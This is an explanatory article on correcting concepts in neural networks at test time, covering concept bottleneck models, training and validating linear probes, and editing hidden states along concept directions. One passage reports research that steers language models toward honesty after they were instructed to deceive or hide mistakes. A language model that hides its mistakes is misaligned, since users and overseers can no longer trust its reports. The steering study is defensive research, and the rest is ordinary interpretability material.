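# Making ordinary neural networks respond to concept corrections through probes

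## Correcting a model's concepts at test time, and why ordinary networks do not allow it

A *concept* is an attribute of a model's input that a person can understand, such as "has stripes" for a photograph of an animal or "shows edema" (fluid in the lungs) for a chest X-ray. It is usually coded 1 for present and 0 for absent. In a concept intervention, a person supplies the right value for a concept while the model is in use, and the model computes its prediction again. Some neural networks have a built-in place for these corrections. Most do not, and more recent work tries to make these ordinary networks accept corrections by editing the numbers they compute on the way to a prediction.

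*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a photograph of a grizzly bear that its classifier labels an otter. The photograph comes from Animals with Attributes 2, a collection of 37,322 animal pictures with 85 yes-or-no attributes. A person looking at it can see the mistake and explain it using two of those attributes, "fierce" and "muscle". Ideally, the person would mark both as present and the label would change to "grizzly bear". An ordinary classifier has no place to mark them, because it turns pixels into a score for each species and none of the numbers it computes in between is labeled "fierce".

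### How a bottleneck model accepts a correction

A concept bottleneck model, or CBM, does have a place for "fierce". Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named this kind of network in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They revived an idea that researchers had used in 2009 to recognize faces and animals, before end-to-end networks overtook it in accuracy.

A CBM has two parts in sequence. The first, h, takes the input x and predicts a value for every concept, ĉ = h(x). The second, g, predicts the target from those values alone, ŷ = g(ĉ). (This notation follows Laguna and colleagues; Koh and colleagues call the first part g and the second f.) Training needs examples labeled with both the concepts c and the target y. A developer can train the two parts separately, with g taking the true concepts as input, or train h first and then train g on h's predictions, or train both together on a weighted sum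 of the concept error and the target error.

To intervene, a person overwrites an entry of ĉ and runs g again. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist using such a model to grade arthritis in a knee X-ray. The model predicts a bone spur, but she recognises it as an image artefact, sets that entry to "absent", and gets a new grade. A CBM allows such interventions "by construction" because the input can affect the output only through the concept values. Once she has changed the entry, the old prediction about the spur can no longer influence the grade.

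In their test on knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist by copying the true concept values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the grade, which runs from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3 (root mean squared error). This correction changes the model's predicted concept and doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the knee. For example, correcting the entry for swelling can improve the predicted grade even if swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it.

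The construction guarantees that g receives the corrected value, but not that g uses it sensibly. When Koh and colleagues trained both parts together and gave the concept error very little weight, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. Correcting a concept can also require choosing what number to write in. In some of their bird classifiers, g takes unbounded scores instead of zeros and ones, so no single number stands for "present". They used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "present" and the 5th for "absent", a choice they called ad hoc.

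### What the bottleneck costs

The first drawback is that somebody has to annotate the training set with concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that a task with m concepts multiplies the annotation cost by m. Few such datasets exist. Of the 123 CBM papers they surveyed, 72 used the same set of 11,788 bird photographs.

A CBM also requires a particular architecture. Koh and colleagues resize one layer to have exactly one unit per concept, then train the network with the concept labels. Someone who already has a good network therefore has to retrain it, which is not always feasible. Laguna and colleagues left the CBM out of one comparison because they did not have the resources to retrain Stable Diffusion, the large image model it would have been built on.

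Bottlenecks have a mixed record on accuracy. Koh and colleagues found that they did as well as standard networks, or slightly better, on the knee X-rays. On the birds, with 200 species to tell apart, the standard network was wrong 17.5% of the time, the jointly trained bottleneck 19.9%, and the other two bottleneck versions about 24%.

The lost accuracy is hardest to recover when the list of concepts leaves out something the target depends on. Skirzyński and colleagues isolated this case with pictures of invented robots, whose body parts determine which of two types they belong to. An end-to-end network reached 88% accuracy. A CBM with the right concepts reached 84.5% before any correction and 92% after full correction, so the corrections more than made up for the accuracy lost to the bottleneck. They then replaced the concept for foot shape with six specific kinds of foot, although the test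 robots had ten. This CBM reached 77.6% before correction and 85.7% after full correction, about two points below the end-to-end network. Four in ten test robots had a kind of foot that was not on the list, so the model had no concept for it that anyone could correct.

Recent work has reduced some of these drawbacks. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes bottlenecks that need no manual concept labels and match the accuracy of an ordinary network on most of six image datasets. But accuracy alone is weak evidence that corrections will work. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that one method for building CBMs with automatic labels came close to ordinary accuracy on the birds even when its concepts were random words. This is a sign of leakage, which means that the concept predictions carry information beyond what the concepts mean. And when Skirzyński and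 colleagues had a machine label the robots' concepts, correcting those concepts lowered the CBM's accuracy from about 72% to about 54%.

### The same correction in a black-box network

A *black-box network* is a network trained only to predict the target, with no concept labels and no concept layer. It still computes its answer in stages, so we can pick a layer and treat the network as two parts without changing it. The part up to that layer is h, the part after it is g, and the prediction is g(h(x)), as before. The output of h, z = h(x), is the *hidden state*.

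*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) describes a concept bottleneck model (CBM) as the special case in which the hidden state at the cut is the list of concept values, each between 0 and 1. A user can therefore read a concept from one entry and correct it by changing that entry. In a black-box network, the hidden state is a long list of unlabeled numbers, and information about a concept such as "fierce" may be spread across many of them.

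Training the network to output concepts alongside its label does not help. Koh and colleagues considered networks that compute the concepts and the target as separate outputs of the same hidden layer. Overwriting the concept output of such a network does not change the predicted target, because no path leads from the concept output to the target output.

A *probe* helps up to a point. It is a small classifier, q, trained after the network to predict the concepts from the hidden state. Koh and colleagues tried linear probes on their standard networks, and the probes got about 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the CBMs. Their more basic objection was that even a probe that predicts a concept accurately does not show how to change the hidden state so that only that concept changes.

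Different edits to the hidden state can produce the same probe reading but different labels. Suppose the hidden state consists of two numbers, and the probe reads "fierce" whenever their sum exceeds 1. The photograph of the bear gives 0.2 and 0.3, so the probe reads "not fierce". Raising either number to 0.9 corrects the reading. Now suppose that g outputs "bear" rather than "otter" only if the first number exceeds 0.5. Raising the first number then changes the label, but raising the second has no effect on it. A real layer may have hundreds of numbers, and far more edits will correct the reading.

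To choose among the edits, Laguna and colleagues take one that satisfies the probe while changing the hidden state as little as possible. Their procedure has three steps.

1. *Probe.* Train q to predict the concepts from the hidden state, on a small set of examples that have concept labels. The large set on which the network itself was trained needs none.
2. *Edit.* For the input in question, search for a new hidden state z' that lies close to z and from which q reads the values that the person supplied.
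3. *Recompute.* Feed z' into g and return the new prediction.

In the bear example, the user corrects several of the probe's readings that are plainly wrong. The upper part of the network then runs on the edited hidden state and returns "grizzly bear", without any retraining or change to the network's design.

On chest X-rays, however, Laguna and colleagues found that the same three steps did not help an ordinary network, possibly because its predictions did not depend much on the concepts. To address this, they add an optional stage that fine-tunes the upper part of the network on edited hidden states until corrections improve its predictions.

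### One input or all of them

Correcting the model's mistake about the bear changes its answer for that photograph only. If the classifier has learned to label any brown animal near water an otter, it will also label the next bear in a river an otter. Fixing the fault itself requires an edit to the model that applies to all inputs. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) draw this distinction in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* and argue for global edits. They turn a trained network into a CBM by fitting a new predictor on top of concept readings, and a user can then change how that predictor uses a concept for all inputs.

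Global edits suit a developer who has found a systematic fault. Laguna and colleagues use *instance-specific* edits, which are meant for someone like a doctor, who handles cases one at a time and knows something about one case that does not apply to the next. Fine-tuning changes the network for every input, but it is done to make later corrections of single inputs effective.

### Why not simply overrule the prediction?

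The bear is a poor example of why concept corrections are useful, because anyone who can see that the animal is fierce and muscular can also see that it is a bear and could enter the right answer directly.

Correcting a concept makes sense when the person knows the concept better than the target. Koh and colleagues give the example of birds, where most people can tell the color of a wing but few can name the exact species. Laguna and colleagues consider doctors. A specialist could in principle override the prediction, but they point out that the link from concepts to target is often nonlinear, meaning that the weight of one finding depends on the others, and that the specialist may not know this link. A doctor may be certain that an X-ray shows edema and still not know how far this should shift a diagnosis, given the rest of the image. She can correct the edema concept and let a model that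 has learned from many thousands of cases combine it with the other findings.

The argument is reasonable, but the chest X-ray experiments in the same paper do little to test it. The target there is whether the image shows any finding, and the concepts are the individual findings, so a doctor who has confirmed one of them, such as edema, already knows the correct prediction.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on people, from two studies with 705 participants in all. In each study, one group could correct a CBM's concepts, while others saw only its predicted label or worked unaided. In the first study, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, a familiar task with rather vague concepts such as "time pressure". Those who could correct concepts were right 83% of the time, compared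 with 81% for those who saw only the label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The second study asked people to tell two species of sparrow apart by features such as a striped chest. Unaided participants were right 73% of the time, those given only the label 79%, and those who could correct concepts 83%. The last two figures do not differ significantly either. But about a third of the people who could make corrections never did, and excluding them raises the figure to 86%, which is just significantly better than the label alone (p = .049). People who make corrections may also try harder, although, as Bogani and colleagues note, the same exclusion made no difference in the email study.

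So there is some support for the idea that corrections help people who can see the concept but do not know the answer. The claim about nonlinear links remains untested, because the models in both studies combined their six concepts in a simple weighted sum. They were also true bottleneck models, in which a correction directly changes the concept value used to make the prediction.

### What a black-box correction has to live up to

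When the radiologist sets "bone spur" to "absent" in a CBM, g receives exactly that value. In a black-box network, g instead receives a hidden state edited so that a probe predicts "absent" from it. Laguna and colleagues concede that such edits are likely to be spurious, and may do harm, if the hidden state does not track the concept or the probe cannot predict it well. The edit may also change concepts that she did not correct, or produce a hidden state unlike any that a real X-ray would give.

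Laguna and colleagues also took an image of a grizzly bear that the network had labelled correctly and, by editing its concepts, got the network to label it a polar bear. This shows that the edits can change the label, but not whether it changed because of the concepts they had named or because of something else that changed with them. A person who corrects a CBM at least knows which values the final prediction depends on. The question to be answered is whether someone who corrects an ordinary network through a probe can ever rely on the result as much.

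## Choosing a layer and training the concept probe

The quality of a correction to a black-box network depends on the probe q used to make it. If q has learned to detect edema partly from an enlarged heart, an edit meant to add edema will partly add an enlarged heart. Training q is quick, and most of the work is finding out which features it uses.

The training has four steps.

1. Set aside examples that the network did not see in training and label them with concepts. Laguna and colleagues set aside a tenth of their 54,276 chest X-rays, or about 5,400, and a fifth of the animal pictures.
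2. Run the network on these examples and record the hidden state z at each candidate layer.
3. For each layer, fit q by making the concept loss as small as possible while the network itself stays fixed. For a concept c coded 0 or 1, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −[c log q(z) + (1 − c) log(1 − q(z))], summed over concepts and examples. It is small when q gives the correct value a high probability.
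4. Score q on labeled examples that played no part in the fitting.

For the last step, Laguna and colleagues use the AUROC, which is the chance that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Linear probes on their black-box networks had an average AUROC across all concepts of 0.99 for the animals and 0.74 for the X-rays.

### Where the labels come from, and how many q needs

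Labels from people are the obvious choice because a person will later make the corrections, but in standard datasets, people often haven't labeled each image individually. For the X-rays, a program extracted the findings from radiologists' written reports, and Laguna and colleagues dropped every image with an uncertain label. In the animal dataset, each species has a single list of attributes, so every photograph of a grizzly bear has the same labels, even for attributes it doesn't show.

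Other models can do the labeling instead. The image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have no concept labels, so Laguna and colleagues used concept descriptions written by the language model GPT-3. They labeled each image with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, by comparing the score for the concept with the score for its negation. This gave them 143 concepts for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they cut 4,751 candidates to 100 by sorting them into 25 groups and keeping four from each, preferring those most strongly associated with the target.

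Such labels cost almost nothing, so a developer can have as many as she likes. But q learns the concept as CLIP labels it, and the held-out score then measures agreement with CLIP. The CIFAR-10 probe's AUROC of 0.71 doesn't measure how often a person would agree with the probe. In the robot experiment described earlier, corrections based on machine labels made a CBM much worse, which is a reason to have a person label at least the test examples.

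Laguna and colleagues also tested how few labels are enough. They used an artificial dataset of 50,000 examples with 30 concepts, built so that the target depends on the input only through the concepts. The full set for training the probe and then fine-tuning the network had 10,000 labeled examples, which they cut in stages to 0.5%, or about 50. Corrections to the fine-tuned network still clearly improved its predictions, with only a moderate drop in performance compared with the full set. The drop was larger for CBMs trained on the same reduced data.

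Fifty labels will rarely be enough for other datasets, because training a probe requires enough examples of the concept's rarer value. Each artificial concept is present in half of the examples, so a sample of 50 has about 25 with the concept and 25 without it. If edema appeared in 2% of X-rays, a sample of 50 would contain about one case.

### A linear probe or a hidden layer

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability. A probe with a hidden layer can also detect concepts that depend on combinations of numbers, such as one that shows only when two numbers are both high or both low. Laguna and colleagues used linear probes for their main results, but in their side experiments, edits made through a probe with a hidden layer improved predictions more.

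The argument for a linear probe is that a flexible one can learn the task by itself, whatever the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model. They then trained the same kind of probe on a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's tag.

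| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large hidden-layer probe does almost as well on random tags, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in the last column "selectivity". Researchers who study edits use that word for how little an edit changes other concepts, so "control gap" is a safer name here.

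Hidden layers can make a probe more accurate. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word in a sentence another word depends on, linear probes reached 89.0% accuracy and probes with one hidden layer reached 92.3%. After tuning to widen the control gap, the one-hidden-layer probe fell slightly behind the linear probe (90.5% against 91.0%), but a probe with two hidden layers stayed ahead at 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that some of the information was in a form the linear probe could not extract. It is sensible to start with a linear probe and add a small hidden layer only if it raises held-out accuracy without closing the control gap. Dropout, which restrains a network by switching off random units during training, did not reliably widen the gap. Training on fewer sentences widened it for parts of speech but made the probes much less accurate on word dependencies.

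Images have no vocabulary, so they need a different control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to build one around any shortcut a probe might exploit. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one language model and 0.26 for the other.

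A probe trained on the animal pictures could rely on species. To check for this, a developer could invent an attribute, assign it to species by coin flip, and train a probe on it. If that probe does as well as the one for "fierce", the "fierce" probe may only be identifying the species and matching each one to a memorized label.

The control gap is a rough guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random tags create an artificially simple task that, unlike real language, is best solved by pure memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe had the smallest control gap of those compared, but other tests suggested that it learned the least by itself. A small gap is a reason to examine a probe more closely, but doesn't by itself disqualify it.

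### When q reads a stand-in

A probe can pass a control task and still detect something that merely correlates with the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) gives the example of horses, which mostly appear in pastures in photographs. A probe for "horse" that responds to grass will do well on typical pictures but fail on a horse in a stable.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can give weight to a correlated feature even when the concept's own features are enough to predict it perfectly.

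Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one that tracks edema and one that tracks an enlarged heart. Two X-rays with edema give (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two without it give (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first number classifies all four correctly, and its boundary is 1 away from the nearest X-ray. A probe that weights both numbers equally also classifies all four correctly, but every X-ray is 1.41 away from its boundary. Training that maximizes the distance to the nearest X-ray produces the second probe, and cross-entropy training tends toward the same solution if the data can be perfectly separated and training runs long enough. The smallest edit that changes this probe's output then changes the heart number as much as the edema number, even though the correction was meant only for edema.

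The proof only requires the correlation to hold for the examples closest to the boundary. Kumar and colleagues also showed the damage in an experiment. They trained a classifier that did not use negation words to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, then repeatedly deleted from its hidden state whatever a probe used to detect negation. The deletions should not have affected the classifier, but whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's data, its accuracy fell to chance.

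In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) respond that experiments of this kind had tested only linear methods for deleting a concept. They found that edits which set a concept to a different value, as a concept correction does, were more reliable. But this doesn't refute the proof, which concerns what a probe learns before any editing. They cite the proof as their reason for removing correlations from the data for the probes they use to check edits.

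More varied training data is a partial remedy. According to *Probing the Probes*, a probe trained as a classifier can rely less on a cue such as pasture as the examples become more diverse and the cue predicts the concept less well. Fifty labeled examples are unlikely to be very diverse, so a set large enough to train an accurate probe may still be too small to keep the probe from relying on such cues.

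### When g does not use what q reads

The upper part of the network, g, plays no role in training q, so the concept loss doesn't favor information that affects the prediction over information that is merely present. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) calls a quantity *readable* if a linear probe can predict it better than chance, and *causal* if an edit along the probe's direction changes the answer more than comparable meaningless edits do.

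On the chest X-rays, the linear probe on the black-box network had an AUROC of 0.743, and the CBM's concept predictions had 0.744. By this measure, the findings were about as readable in the ordinary network as in the bottleneck, but corrections helped the ordinary network only after fine-tuning.

Recent experiments on other kinds of model found the same separation more directly. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could read many task variables in a network that solves Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles. Deleting the directions the probes found did little harm, or about as much as deleting random ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's hidden state into separate features and changes them one group at a time. Changing some features affected the probe's reading but not the model's behavior, while changing a smaller set affected both.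 So some of what q reads may be usable, but we can't tell which part from its accuracy.

The layer where a probe works best can be the wrong one to edit. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), probes read a language model's estimate of its partner's expertise best at layer 8, but changing the estimate there had no effect on the output. Changes began to have an effect near layer 36. There was no such gap between layers when the expertise was stated outright, and the paper hypothesizes that the gap grows with how much the model has to infer. If this also holds for images, where a network must infer every concept from pixels, it favors editing at later layers.

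A linear probe is also more likely to work at a later layer, because near the output, whatever determines the prediction has to be in a form that a linear layer can use. But a later cut leaves less computation for g. On the artificial data, Laguna and colleagues cut the network just before its last layer, so g is only a weighted sum converted to a probability. A given change to z then shifts that sum by the same amount regardless of the rest of the input, so g cannot make the effect of one finding depend on another. For the animals and X-rays, they left two layers after the cut.

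Choosing a later layer is not a reliable rule for every network, though. In Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that edits had the largest effect at layer 5. A full probe scored perfectly at every layer, so it could not help locate this one. A simpler probe that read a single direction narrowed the search to layers 0 to 15.

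Ranking layers by control gap instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its control gap was wider on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that individual words are easier to recognize in the first layer, which helps a probe that memorizes. Probe scores are therefore best for ruling out layers where the concept is unreadable. The best way to choose among the rest is to make trial edits on held-out examples and compare them with random edits of the same size.

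### Checks before the first edit

Each concept needs its own score. An average over 13 chest findings can be high even when q predicts one of them no better than chance, and the interface should not offer that finding for correction.

The score also has to be compared with what guessing would achieve. In the sentences that Canby and colleagues used for testing, 69.8% of the subjects were singular, so a probe could reach that accuracy by always answering "singular". Scores can be more misleading for rare concepts. The X-ray probe had a low Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) of 0.046, but predicting 5% every time for a finding present in 5% of images would score almost as low, at 0.0475. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a probe finds rare cases without false alarms, was only 0.17 for the X-rays, compared with 0.98 for the animals.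 Reporting accuracy separately for "present" and "absent" also reveals this weakness.

The developer then builds a control task based on the grouping that q could most easily exploit, such as the species or the hospital that took the X-ray. If the control gap is small, the developer can try a smaller probe or another layer.

The last check is to test q on data in which correlated concepts are independent. In Canby and colleagues' test sentences that had a second noun before the verb, as in "the boy with the keys", that noun was singular in about 86% of cases when the subject was singular and about 71% when the subject was plural. For the probes that check edits, they discarded sentences at random until the number of one noun no longer predicted the number of the other. The probe for the subject still reached 99.4% accuracy in the final layer, so the subject's number could be detected without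 relying on that correlation. With X-rays, the developer would keep equal numbers of images showing both edema and an enlarged heart, only edema, only an enlarged heart, and neither. She should also test the edema probe only on X-rays that show some finding, since otherwise it could score well by detecting any abnormality.

Kumar and colleagues express the result of this kind of test as a *spuriousness score*. They compare the probe's accuracy on examples that break the usual correlation with that of a clean probe, trained on data in which the correlated label never varies. If q gets 60% of these examples right and the clean probe gets 90%, the score is 1 − 60/90, or about 0.33. A score of zero means that q does as well as the clean probe.

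In the animal dataset, no selection of images can separate a concept from the species, because all pictures of a species share the same labels. The developer can instead hold out whole species, training q on 40 of the 50 and testing it on the other ten. A probe that has only learned which species count as "fierce" will do badly on the held-out species.

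## Moving a hidden state along a linear concept direction

Once a linear probe has passed these checks, a developer can calculate an edit with a single formula. The formula uses the probe's score, w·z + b, where z is the hidden state, w is the list of the probe's weights, and b is a constant. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a positive score means the concept is more likely present than absent. To correct the concept, the developer picks a target score s and finds the hidden state z' closest to z that has that score.

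### The smallest edit

Any change to z is the sum of a step along w and a step at right angles to w. The step at right angles doesn't affect the score and only makes the edit longer, so the smallest edit lies entirely along w. Writing it as z' = z + tw gives a new score of w·z + b + t|w|², where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. Setting this equal to s and solving for t gives

z' = z + ((s − w·z − b) / |w|²) w

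The length of the edit is |s − w·z − b| / |w|.

If w = (3, 4), b = 0 and z = (−1, 0), the current score is −3, so reaching a target score of 2 means raising it by 5. Since |w|² = 25, t = 5/25 = 0.2 and the step is tw = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The new hidden state is (−0.4, 0.8), and its score is −1.2 + 3.2 = 2. Reaching the same score by changing only the second coordinate would take a step of length 1.25, and changing only the first would take about 1.67.

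*LiSeCo* (2024) applies this kind of edit to language models. It trains a linear probe at each layer to score text for an attribute, and derives a formula for the best edit that keeps the hidden state in the region the probe classifies as safe. The calculation requires little enough compute to run while the model generates text.

### Correcting several concepts at once

A doctor may want to correct the edema score without changing the score for an enlarged heart. Correcting one score and then the other doesn't work if the two probes' directions aren't perpendicular. Suppose the edema probe has weights (1, 0), the heart probe has weights (1, 1), and the hidden state is (0, 0), so both scores are 0. Raising the edema score to 1 moves the hidden state to (1, 0), which also raises the heart score to 1. Bringing the heart score back to 0 moves the hidden state to (0.5, −0.5), which lowers the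 edema score to 0.5.

The solution is to set both scores together. Let W be a matrix with one probe's weights in each row, and let b and s list the constants and the target scores. The smallest edit that reaches every target is

z' = z + W⁺(s − Wz − b)

Here W⁺ is the *pseudoinverse* of W, which equals Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹ as long as no probe's weights are a linear combination of the others'. With one probe, this is the earlier formula. In the example, it gives (1, −1), where the edema score is 1 and the heart score is 0.

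Keeping the heart score fixed lengthens the edit from 1 to 1.41, and the edit gets much longer as the probes become more alike. If the heart probe had weights (1, 0.1), the edit would be (1, −10). If the two probes had identical weights, no hidden state could give them different scores, and the pseudoinverse would return a compromise that misses both targets. The developer therefore has to decide, for each concept the doctor has not corrected, whether to hold its score fixed by including its row in W or to let it change.

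### Choosing the target score

The doctor enters a 1 for "present", but a linear probe gives a probability of exactly 1 only at an infinite score, so the developer has to choose a finite one.

The simplest target is a fixed probability p. It corresponds to a score of log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.2 for 90%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. The size of the edit needed to reach a given probability depends on how confident the probe is. If longer training doubles w and b, the probe's boundary stays in the same place, but a hidden state on the boundary has to move only half as far to reach 90%. With an overconfident probe, an edit to 90% may be too small to affect the network's prediction.

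Setting the target to the average score of labeled examples that have the concept avoids this problem, because doubling the weights doubles the average too. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use a target of this kind to make language models more honest. They trained a probe on responses to 50 scenarios in which a model either admits or hides a mistake. While the model writes, their method moves only hidden states on the dishonest side of the boundary, shifting each along w until its score reaches the average for honest responses plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

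They also tried reflecting hidden states across the boundary, so that a score of −3 becomes 3 and a score of −0.2 becomes 0.2. This barely changes states that are only slightly wrong, but it is less suitable for concept corrections, because a doctor who says edema is present means the same thing whether the probe's score was −3 or −0.2.

When the models were instructed to deceive, both methods restored much of their honesty. Adding the same fixed step to every hidden state did too, but it did more damage to the models' general abilities and made long conversations more repetitive. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) similarly reports that adding a fixed step and setting a target position had almost the same effect on behavior when matched for strength, and that setting the position mainly helped to keep the text coherent at extreme strengths.

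A third choice is a quantile of the probe's scores on real inputs, such as the 95th percentile that Koh and colleagues used for their bird classifiers. This makes the edit strong but keeps the score within the range of real inputs. For rare concepts, the quantile should come only from examples that have the concept. If edema appears in 2% of X-rays and the probe scores those X-rays highest, the 95th percentile over all X-rays is the score of an image without edema.

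### Quantile targets in a deepfake detector

In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) used quantile targets to edit a black-box network that labels images of faces as real or fake. Without concept labels, an automatic method found 16 concepts in the hidden state after the network's twelfth block and gave each one two directions, one for detecting it in a patch of the image and another for adding or removing it. Vanian and colleagues then named the concepts, for example "fake-mouth" and "real-eyes", based on the part of the face where each appeared, the label it favored and the patches that activated it most.

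They edited only concepts that strongly influenced the prediction. To add one, they copied the pattern of locations where it was active in another image and set its value there to a top quantile. To remove one, they used a bottom quantile. They left a concept alone if it already fitted the target label.

These edits corrected 99.8% of the detector's misclassifications. Vanian and colleagues also tracked the network's "real" and "fake" scores through each edit on 20 images, half of them misclassified. On average, the scores moved in the intended direction. When they replaced all the concept values in one image with those from a second image, the detector's prediction matched its prediction for the second image 87.34% of the time.

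Vanian and colleagues chose the edits to push the prediction toward a label they already knew to be correct, which makes the 99.8% less impressive than it looks. Someone correcting concepts would report what they see in the image without knowing the label. The result shows that the edits can flip the detector's answer, but not that accurate corrections would.

The meaning of the concepts is also unclear. "Real-skin" was active in every real image and every fake one, across all four forgery methods. Another concept was active in 0.0% of images, yet moving along its direction favored "real" with a sensitivity score of 0.98 out of 1. So a direction can strongly affect the prediction even if the network never detects the matching concept in any image.

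### Crossing several boundaries with AlterRep

A network can encode the same concept along several directions, so an edit along one may leave traces of the old value in the others. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a method called AlterRep.

1. Train a linear classifier to detect the concept and record its direction.
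2. Remove the component along that direction from every hidden state, and train a new classifier on what remains. Repeat this to get a set of directions at right angles to each other. Ravfogel and colleagues used eight.
3. To write "present" into a hidden state, make its component along each of these directions positive. To write "absent", make each one negative. In both cases, multiply the size of the component by a constant α, which they set to 4. The rest of the hidden state stays the same.

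If a hidden state has components of −0.5 and 0.3 along two such directions and α is 4, AlterRep changes them to 2 and 1.2 to mark the concept as present, or to −2 and −1.2 to mark it as absent. It multiplies the size of each component by α instead of moving it to a target score, so a component that starts near zero stays fairly close to zero, and one that already has the right sign still moves.

Using more directions removes more of the old value but also alters more of the hidden state. The hidden state of BERT-base, the language model Ravfogel and colleagues used in much of their work, has 768 numbers, so 768 directions would cover all of it.

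Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to test whether BERT relies on grammar when it fills in a missing verb. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" should agree with "skater", because "the officers love" is a separate clause. They hid the verb and edited the hidden state at its position to indicate that the verb belonged inside that clause. If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, the edit should make "are" more likely, to agree with "officers". Editing the middle layers had this effect, although every layer contained information about clause boundaries. The edits also worked to a considerable extent on types of clause that were not used to find the directions.

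However, AlterRep may not work best in the middle layers, since Canby and colleagues found nonlinear edits more reliable than linear ones in BERT's early and middle layers.

### Why the best direction for reading can be wrong for writing

All the edits along w assume that when a concept changes, the hidden state moves in the same direction the probe uses to detect that concept. This can be false even for a perfect probe.

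Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, z1 = c + n and z2 = n, where c is 1 if the X-ray shows edema and 0 if it doesn't, and n is the image's brightness. The probe can recover c exactly by subtracting z2 from z1, so its weights are w = (1, −1). For an image without edema, the smallest edit that raises the probe's score from 0 to 1 is (0.5, −0.5), since |w|² is 2. But if the image had shown edema at the same brightness, its hidden state would have differed by (1, 0).

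The edited hidden state is the one that a darker X-ray with edema would produce, because z2 has dropped by 0.5. The probe's output doesn't depend on brightness, but the probe gives z2 a negative weight to cancel the brightness in z1, so the edit lowers z2. This differs from the problem that Kumar and colleagues identified, where a probe relies on a feature that correlates with the concept.

How much this matters depends on the upper part of the network, g. If g outputs z1 − z2, as the probe does, both edits raise its output by 1. If g uses only z1, the probe's edit has half the effect it should. If g uses only z2, edema should have no effect, but the probe's edit lowers the output by 0.5.

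*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) therefore uses separate directions for reading and writing concepts, and the deepfake study uses their method. Kůr and colleagues also separate the two, using an encoder to read concepts from the hidden state and a decoder to turn concepts back into a hidden state.

The probe can still determine how far to move. If d is the writing direction, the edit that reaches score s is

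z' = z + ((s − w·z − b) / (w·d)) d

With d = (1, 0), this gives the correct step of (1, 0). If w·d is close to zero, the step becomes very large, which is a sign that w and d shouldn't be used together.

### Estimating the writing direction

The simplest estimate of d is the *mean difference*, which is the average hidden state of examples with the concept minus the average hidden state of examples without it. In the X-ray example, brightness cancels out if its average is the same in both groups, leaving (1, 0).

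Another estimate uses the probe's scores. For each number in the hidden state, it divides the covariance between that number and the score by the score's variance. This measures how much the number typically changes when the score rises by 1. Stefan Haufe and colleagues developed the formula in 2014 for brain imaging, where researchers also confused the weights that detect a signal with the pattern the signal produces. In the X-ray example, it also gives (1, 0) if edema and brightness are independent.

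In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to image classifiers. They calculated the covariance with the concept's label instead of with a probe's score, and showed that for yes-or-no labels the result is the mean difference. To find the true direction, they made an artificial change to images, such as adding a timestamp to a photograph of a skin lesion, and took the difference between the hidden states for the changed and unchanged versions. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than a linear classifier's weights were, although the classifier was better at telling the two groups of images apart.

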